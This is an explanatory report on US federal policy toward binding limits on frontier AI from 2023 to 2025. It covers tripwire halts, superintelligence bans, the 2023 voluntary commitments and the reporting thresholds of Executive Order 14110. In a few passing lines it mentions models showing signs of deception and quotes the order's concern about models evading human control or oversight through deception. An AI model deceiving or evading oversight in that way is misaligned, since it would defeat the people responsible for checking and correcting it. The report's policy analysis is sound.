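# United States federal policy on binding AI limits, 2023 to 2025

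## What binding limits, tripwire halts and superintelligence bans are

From 2023 to 2025, the US federal government had to decide how far the law should restrain the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden's administration collected promises from AI companies and then required reports on the largest models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and made faster development the goal. Meanwhile, researchers and campaigners argued for two stronger measures. A tripwire halt is an agreed duty to stop training or deploying a model once a stated condition is met, usually a measured dangerous capability, until stated safeguards exist. A superintelligence ban prohibits building AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it applies from the start.

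A tripwire halt or a superintelligence ban could be a binding limit, meaning a rule that a developer or a state is legally required to obey, backed by a penalty or other enforcement. The developers are the few companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### The federal instruments

Washington has several ways to limit what these companies do, and they differ a good deal in reach and in staying power.

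| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Anyone the text covers, companies included | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
| Agency rule | Those the rule covers, within the limits of the statute behind it | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | Federal officials and agencies; companies only where some other legal power reaches them | The same president or any later one, at once; Congress, where it delegated the power; courts |
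| Export control | Anyone who sends the listed technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States | The Commerce Department, at a president's direction; Congress |
| Treaty | The United States; companies only if the treaty takes effect as domestic law or Congress passes a law to carry it out | In modern practice, the president alone |
| Executive agreement | The United States; companies on much the same terms as under a treaty | Usually the president, unless Congress has limited withdrawal |
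| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, in law | The company that made it |

A statute is the most durable of these because a new president cannot repeal one alone but can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, gave this advice in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted in *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*.

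Final agency rules are harder to undo than orders. To undo a final rule, a new administration must go through rulemaking again, which generally means publishing a proposal and taking public comments, but it may be able to stop an unfinished rule on its first day (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Guidance documents, in which agencies explain how they read existing law, are typically easier to withdraw, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*. Congress can also overturn a rule through ordinary legislation or the fast-track procedure of the Congressional Review Act, or deny the agency money to carry it out, according to the Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

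An executive order is a president's written instruction to the government. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress. Orders usually affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). A president therefore generally needs authority from a statute to impose requirements on AI developers. The order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the power to demand information. That power is much narrower than a power to stop a training run, and a president who ordered a halt with weak statutory authority should expect a lawsuit. Richards wrote that courts decide whether a president may act at all by using a three-part analysis from the *Youngstown*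 case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

A new president can also easily reverse a predecessor's executive order. The Congressional Research Service illustrated this with an order George H. W. Bush issued in April 1992, which required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009.

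Under export controls, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send listed technology abroad or to give it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". Congress exempted these controls from most of the ordinary rulemaking process, so the department can impose or withdraw them quickly. Violators face penalties, but the controls govern where technology goes, so a developer with no foreign customers or staff could in principle keep training models under even the strictest of them.

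Treaties are the hardest to enter, because two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president may ratify, as Rynearson explained in an interview published by the Senate. Leaving is much easier. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) traces how Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, how the two branches shared the power to end treaties through the 19th century, and how withdrawal by the president alone became the norm in the 20th. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In a 2020 opinion that binds the executive branch but not the courts, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to withdraw.

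An AI treaty might need 67 Senate votes for ratification, and a president might be able to withdraw from it just by giving notice. A statute passed to carry out the treaty would stay in force until Congress repealed it or it expired under its own terms. That statute would probably matter more to a developer than the treaty itself.

Commentators cited by Mulligan estimate that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which do not require the Senate vote that treaties do. Some rest on a statute or an earlier treaty. Others rest only on the president's constitutional powers, and a president can generally end those alone. Joint declarations and other non-binding instruments create no legal duty, though breaking them may have political consequences.

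### Tripwire halts

The idea of stopping on a pre-agreed signal entered AI policy in 2023, when companies began to publish safety policies built around dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, set it out in general terms in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He defined an if-then commitment as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of those companies, and has a financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

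In this scheme, the halt is a fallback for developers whose safeguards are not ready. A tripwire halt needs four parts: a condition, someone who measures it, a duty to stop, and terms for resuming. Karnofsky outlines all four in his main example, a model that gives novices real help with a biological or chemical weapon.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. A model meets the condition if it can advise this person as effectively as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of success if they try to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's illustrative numbers, from the earlier paper, are $50,000, six months and a chance above 10 percent. Few people have the skills to build such a weapon, and even fewer also want to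 use those skills. The worry is that such a model would remove the skill barrier for anyone with access to it.

This is hard to measure. The ideal experiment would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. Karnofsky calls the hardest feasible test of this sort a "limit eval". Simpler tests, such as biology questions, can help rule out the danger, because a model that fails the easy task will probably fail the hard one. A pass is less informative, since the model may have memorised similar problems, and a failure can mislead if the testers did not draw out the model's best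 performance. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model comes near the threshold.

In 2024 it was unsettled who would do the measuring. AI companies had their own teams, and the US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart were also building tests. Karnofsky expected success to depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation.

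The duty to stop follows from two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this likely means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

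The same safeguards determine when work can resume. For example, an outside team might try to extract the dangerous advice and certify the protections only if it cannot. If nobody can state the conditions for resuming, a halt has no natural end. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for such a halt. It claims that a reasonable person writing tripwires in 2020 would have included signs of deceptive behaviour in AI, that models have since shown such signs or nearly so, and that companies should pause because nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate.

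Karnofsky lists six candidate tripwires. Besides the novice weapon-maker, they cover help for state weapons programmes, two kinds of cyber capability, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research. To qualify, a capability had to threaten very large damage, such as a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion. It also had to require safeguards that take real effort, because developers can simply adopt easy ones without a tripwire.

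The scheme has critics on both sides. Those who think catastrophe is close say it permits too much. One critic, replying to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a proposal to write if-then commitments into an agreement between states, asks whether the plan is to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Others doubt that anyone can weigh the costs and benefits of a technology before it exists. Karnofsky himself concedes that careful developers might stop while careless ones carry on, and he allows early voluntary commitments an escape clause for that case. That clause may be sensible for a company acting alone, but it also lets the halt lapse when competition is fiercest.

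In September 2024 he thought it was likely too early for policymakers to prescribe specific if-then commitments, and he imagined that practices might be mature enough for regulation in perhaps two years. The lack of a federal tripwire in 2024 is poor evidence that officials had rejected the idea, because a leading advocate was not yet asking for one.

### Superintelligence bans

A ban forbids building superintelligence before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous. It may be permanent or last until set conditions are met, as in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. If the ban is conditional, a developer must show that the conditions hold before proceeding. Under a tripwire, the developer may proceed until evidence of danger appears, and only then must show that its safeguards work.

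This difference determines whether a training run goes ahead when the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time. MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, so a model may have a dangerous ability that testers didn't find. If a company's tests before a large training run are inconclusive, a tripwire without a generous buffer lets the run go ahead, while a ban that covers the run stops it.

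Superintelligence bans also pose a measurement problem, because nobody can test a system for superhuman ability before it exists. A regulator would have to police something earlier and easier to observe, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute limit would block some harmless projects and might miss a dangerous one that needed less compute.

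A government could consistently accept a tripwire halt and reject a superintelligence ban. It could also consistently do the reverse, though that is less likely. An official might trust ordinary law enforcement to deal with weapons but still want nobody to build a machine smarter than everyone. The two proposals overlap most in Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research, which a model crosses when it can do the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost. A halt at that point could delay superintelligence even if no law mentioned it.

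### How to read the record

Five questions bring out how close any federal measure came to a binding halt:

- Was there a trigger?
- Who measured it?
- Was anyone obliged to stop?
- Who could enforce that duty?
- Could it survive a change of president?

OpenAI's safety framework, as it stood in 2024, shows why the questions need to go together. Its trigger was a "critical" risk score after mitigation, which barred further development of the model. OpenAI measured the risk itself, and its duty to stop was a promise that no federal agency could enforce. A change of president would not have affected the framework, but only because the federal government had no part in it.

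A ban does not need a trigger, so the first two questions become what it prohibits and who can decide that the conditions for lifting it have been met.

Much of what officials said in these years concerned "regulation" in general, which is weaker evidence of their views on halts or bans than a direct statement would be. Regulation includes measures such as reporting duties, licences, liability for harm and rules against discrimination. An official can oppose all of these as burdens on today's products and still want to stop a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Karnofsky aimed his framework partly at such people, since anyone who thinks the dangerous capability is far off can expect the commitment to require little beyond the tests.

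The inference still has some value, because a binding halt is itself a regulation, and an administration that dismantles testing and reporting makes a halt harder to carry out, whatever it thinks of halts. The same caution applies to officials who favoured safety testing, since their support doesn't show what they would have done about a bad result. General hostility to regulation is stronger evidence of opposition to bans. A ban takes effect at once and without proof of danger, so an official who rejects even light duties as premature has the same reason to reject a ban.

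## The voluntary commitments of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, in March 2023. About two weeks later, more than a thousand people had signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

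The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Meanwhile, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the request was narrow, since other AI research and the use of systems already on sale could continue.

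The pause proposed in the letter would have started at once, without waiting for a test to reveal a dangerous capability, so it was not a tripwire halt. It was not a superintelligence ban either, because it covered any model stronger than GPT-4, however far that model fell short of superintelligence. The letter did not define "more powerful." The FAQs refer to "larger" models. Size is easier to check than power, but it isn't the same thing.

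Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) collected several objections to the letter. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that only governments could make every team stop, and that governments should not pause technologies they do not understand. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI companies, thought the signatories were exaggerating what language models could do.

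### Washington's answer to the letter

On 30 March a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" across the government. She had nothing to announce. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had said that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause on AI development. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she referred again to the comprehensive process. She took no position on either the six-month pause or an indefinite one.

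Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came a little closer to an answer. She told Axios that there was a lot of talk about pulling the plug, but "I'm not sure there is a single plug". She expressed doubt that a halt would work but left open whether she wanted one. When a reporter asked Biden on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to Miller's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals*. He added that companies were responsible for making their products safe before releasing them.

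The clearest refusals came from the Defense Department. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023), the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said he did not personally favour a six-month pause because potential adversaries overseas would not stop. Three weeks later, in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023), he rejected the idea more bluntly: "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." He was speaking about the government's own use of AI and had no authority over what OpenAI or Google trained.

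Congress was no more receptive. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that policymakers were slow to respond, and that Senator Mike Rounds objected to the pause at a hearing in April, where he also warned that foreign adversaries would benefit from AI. Matheny (2023), the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, saw some merit in the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that nobody could steal their models. A pause on those grounds would naturally end once the models were secure.

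The administration was not hostile to regulation. In July Prabhakar compared regulation to the brakes on a car and denied that it would give China an advantage (Fortune, *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages*, 2023). But the administration had already begun to pursue voluntary commitments. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI developers (Boak, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*, 2023). Eleven weeks later the White House announced a set of commitments.

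### The eight promises

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Stability AI's chief executive had signed the pause letter. Apple joined in July 2024. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), contains eight promises.

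| Promise | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | Red-team major public releases, meaning attack them on purpose to find flaws, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks |
| Information sharing | Join or set up a forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies |
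| Security | Limit access to unreleased model weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats |
| Outside reports | Reward people who find and responsibly disclose weaknesses |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images |
| Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of significant new public models |
| Societal research | Support work on bias, privacy, child protection and AI safety |
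| Social benefit | Support frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help to educate students, workers and citizens |

Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text applies it only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that this covered only the next generation of models. These are nearly the same models that the signatories of the March letter wanted nobody to train before late September. By July the White House and seven companies had agreed on how the companies would behave when they released such models.

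For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the best their own developer has made. A company well behind OpenAI would therefore have to test its next flagship model, which the July wording would have exempted until the company overtook the leaders. The September text also loosens some terms. It makes information sharing subject to privacy law and contracts, and companies commit to examining each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

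Both versions state that companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The administration presented the commitments as a stopgap. The introduction to the July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and adds that managing the risks will take new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement.

### No duty to stop

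None of the July commitments requires a company to stop training a model or to withhold one from release. The word "training" appears only once in the text, in a promise to support the education and training of students and workers.

The testing promise applies when a company is about to release a major model to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering the promise. The companies agreed to test for several of the capabilities that Holden Karnofsky later proposed as tripwires, including help with building weapons, but the commitments set no consequence for finding one. Under the reporting promise, a company publishes the results of the tests it ran to judge whether a model was fit for deployment. This implies that someone will make that judgement, but the promise leaves the decision to the company and does not require it to hold back a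 model that fails.

The introduction has one sentence that sounds stronger, which says companies have a duty to ensure that a product is safe before the public can use it. Read literally, this would keep an unsafe model off the market, but the next sentence explains that the duty means testing the systems, assessing their risks and publishing the results. The security promise has a similar gap. Karnofsky's scheme would forbid a developer even to keep a dangerous model that it could not protect from theft, whereas the 2023 text calls for good protection but does not specify what happens if a company cannot provide it.

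No agency had the power to enforce the commitments either, although general law against deceptive business practices might have reached a company that lied about its testing. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments call for some outside oversight but don't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. In comments published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist argued for something closer to a limit, writing that there should probably be guardrails on a developer's ability to widely distribute a model that could be used to threaten national security.

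### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to check whether companies had kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally, and scored all 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

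The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent and the September group about 45 percent.

Some of the high marks mean little. Labelling scored 92 percent, largely because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

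The results were weakest on the security of model weights, which was Matheny's reason for considering a pause. Wang and colleagues put the average for this promise at 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The two figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. In both cases, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two marks out of three.

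The testing results are more relevant to tripwires, and they were also poor. Seven companies had published adequate evidence of internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered all the listed risk areas. They were also the only two to meet the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

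A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough published evidence that a company had kept a commitment. A low score does not prove that the company broke its word, because apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish what they did. A company might also have good reasons to keep its security for model weights private. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may only have described what it was already doing. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

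The study does establish that the public could not check most of these promises a year or more after the companies made them. The White House had asked for commitments without setting up a way to monitor them. This matters for any future tripwire because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has found a dangerous capability if they don't know whether it has tested for one.

### Bletchley Park and London

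The administration took a similar approach abroad. In November 2023 the United States joined 28 other signatories, including China and the European Union, in the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Wang and colleagues quote its two aims. The governments would identify AI safety risks "of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from the companies, better evaluations and tools for safety testing. The declaration set no threshold at which anyone had to stop, and as a joint declaration it created no legal duty.

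Vice President Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened. She acknowledged that AI might enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale or help design biological weapons, and that people call such threats existential because they could endanger humanity. She said these threats demanded global action. She then extended the term to harms to individuals, asking whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman to face threats from an abusive partner with deepfake images, or for a family to see a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition.

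In her speech, Harris gave present harms equal standing with catastrophic risks, which changes which remedies look useful. A patient who loses health coverage because of an algorithm needs someone to audit it and hear his appeal, and a halt to training larger models would not help him. Harris also argued that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies would put profit ahead of their customers and public safety, and she called for legislation. Her speech is therefore good evidence that the administration wanted AI regulation, but weak evidence of its position on halts.

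### The dispute over voluntary promises

The White House defended voluntary commitments mainly on grounds of speed. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as working with companies to take steps "now" while it moved urgently on regulation. No statute gave a federal agency the power to license or stop a frontier model, and the licensing ideas in Congress were not close to becoming law, so waiting for a statute could have meant having nothing. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before anyone writes rules, as Wang and colleagues concede.

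They nevertheless argue that, because nobody faces a penalty, a company can decline to join voluntary commitments, join and do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that no outsider can verify. Meanwhile, the public may believe that the company is taking significant action. They add that even well-meaning companies struggle when a measure requires them all to act together. This last problem led Karnofsky to allow an escape clause in early voluntary halts.

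The White House had already conceded much of this when it called the commitments a first step. Whether a second step would follow depended largely on Congress. Wang and colleagues observe that when the government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, it left the commitments in place. Revoking them would have achieved little because they were not legally binding. The government returned to the voluntary model in its September 2026 accord with AI companies.

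### What 2023 implies for halts and bans

The evidence is mixed on whether the Biden White House would have supported tripwire halts, which would require a developer to hold back a model that failed its tests. It wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and said that binding law should follow, so it might well have accepted such a requirement. However, it was in talks with the leading developers in July 2023 and could have asked them to promise this voluntarily, which needed no statute. The published text contains no such promise. Perhaps officials never asked, or perhaps the companies refused. Several of the same companies accepted thresholds for holding back a model at Seoul in May 2024, so even if the promise was unobtainable in 2023, it probably did not stay that way for long.

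There is less evidence on a superintelligence ban, but it suggests the administration would have refused one. No senior official endorsed even the six-month pause. In the July text, the White House assumed that companies would build models more powerful than GPT-4 and asked them to develop frontier systems for the public good. That is hard to reconcile with a ban, though the text was not about superintelligence.

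Sherman objected to a pause in which the United States stopped and its rivals did not, but the signatories had asked for one that included all key actors. His objection would apply more strongly to a permanent unilateral ban, which would give adversaries far longer than six months to catch up. An official could share his worry and still accept a ban that China verifiably observed. At Bletchley, with China present, the United States agreed to shared research and separate national policies.

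## The October 2023 executive order and its reporting thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit at Bletchley Park opened. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful models. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying the voluntary commitments of July. This is partly right, because companies now had to give the government information about their testing and security, but they still did not have to meet any particular standard in either.

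### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

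The definition gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Holden Karnofsky later proposed a similar tripwire about novices. A model might also find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, against many targets. Or it might pose a risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This last example is the closest in section 4.2 to the fear behind a superintelligence ban, that people could lose control of what they build. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses.

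Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and the steps they had taken to meet their safety objectives

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not clearly require companies to run any tests, and a company that had not tested for these risks had no results to report.

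Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

### The legal power behind the reports

The order imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep industry able to supply the military. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

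Anyone who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court to order compliance. The fine would be trivial for a company that spends many millions of dollars on a training run, although the prison term might worry the executive who decided to refuse. These enforcement powers made the reporting duty binding, unlike the July promises.

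Other parts of section 4.2 covered foreign customers and relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models that might aid cyberattacks. The companies would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information. This was the closest section 4.2 came to a prohibition, and a reseller could avoid it by filing the reports.

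### The thresholds and the arithmetic

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which its developer may not know until after training. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, so the order used that to decide who had to report. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and it supplied interim thresholds:

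- for models in general, more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins, more than 10²³ operations
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with the machines in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second

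A cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At its theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, it would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of peak, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

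A cluster of this size was very large in 2023. Nvidia's H100, then the leading training chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so reaching the cluster threshold would take about 100,000 of them. A developer with a tenth of that capacity could still cross the model threshold by training for about 289 days at 40 percent utilization, which is one reason to have a separate threshold for models.

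OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold. They put Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. For ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, Biohub's *ESM3* gives the developers' own figure of over 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long a cluster exactly at the threshold would take to do each amount of training.

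| Training run | Operations | Time at theoretical peak | Time at 40 percent use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological threshold | 10²³ | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| ESM3 | over 10²⁴ | at least 2.8 hours | at least 6.9 hours |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 days | 5.8 days |
| General threshold | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| Grok-3 (estimate) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 53 days | 133 days |

When Biden signed the order, the general reporting threshold was higher than the computation used to train the best-known model on the market. Within 16 months, a company had released a model trained with more than four times the threshold. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and ESM3 exceeded it at least tenfold.

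### What a halt would have needed

If a company had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024, and its red team had found that the model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, the company would have had to report the finding to the Commerce Department, along with any steps it had taken in response. Nothing in section 4.2 would have let the department forbid the company from continuing training or releasing the model the next day.

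The department could not easily have warned the public either. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing its information unless the president determines that withholding it is against the interest of the national defence. Officials could have tried persuasion or looked for another law that applied. One candidate, an export rule on model weights, was not issued until January 2025.

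A rule to halt work on dangerous models would have needed a different trigger, because using more than 10²⁶ operations in training shows that a model is large, but not whether it is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models already named suitable dangers, but someone would have had to decide how much help with a weapon was too much and which test would measure it. The government would then have had to require developers to run that test and find a way to check the results, since a company has a reason not to test thoroughly if the results could halt its work.

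Some official would also have needed the legal power to order a stop, and published terms for lifting it. This was probably the largest gap. Section 706 of the Defense Production Act lets a court forbid acts that violate the Act, but training a dangerous model did not violate it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lists other powers. Title I lets the president set priorities among contracts and allocate materials, and Title III provides for loans, purchases and equipment. A determined administration might have argued that it could allocate computing chips away from a dangerous training run. Biden's order did not claim this power, and the argument would have been awkward because Congress wrote these powers mainly to increase industrial production.

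The order's wording also suggests that it was not meant to halt AI development. Section 4.2 gives its purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", and a halt would have interrupted that availability.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The same day, the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the survey, which was to cover large training projects and safety testing. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that the government had used the Act to "compel"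 reports, especially of safety test results, and that the department had proposed a draft of the rule for cloud companies.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed making the survey a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

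The proposal kept the general threshold for models but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by a fast link. The proposal left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

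The bureau argued that a law about defence production should cover such reports because makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI. It said the government therefore needed to know which advanced models American companies were building and whether the military's suppliers could rely on them. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, since foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. The bureau said the information would also help determine whether the government should act "to stimulate development" of dual-use models. It mentioned investment in defence and safeguards against theft or misuse as responses to dangerous capabilities, but did not mention stopping a developer.

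The bureau took comments until 11 October. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The department had not finalised the rule by then, and the quarterly reporting system never started.

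The bureau collected information through its survey, so companies did report under the order. The department did not publish which companies answered or which models they described, so the public record does not show whether anyone reported a particular model above 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the general threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

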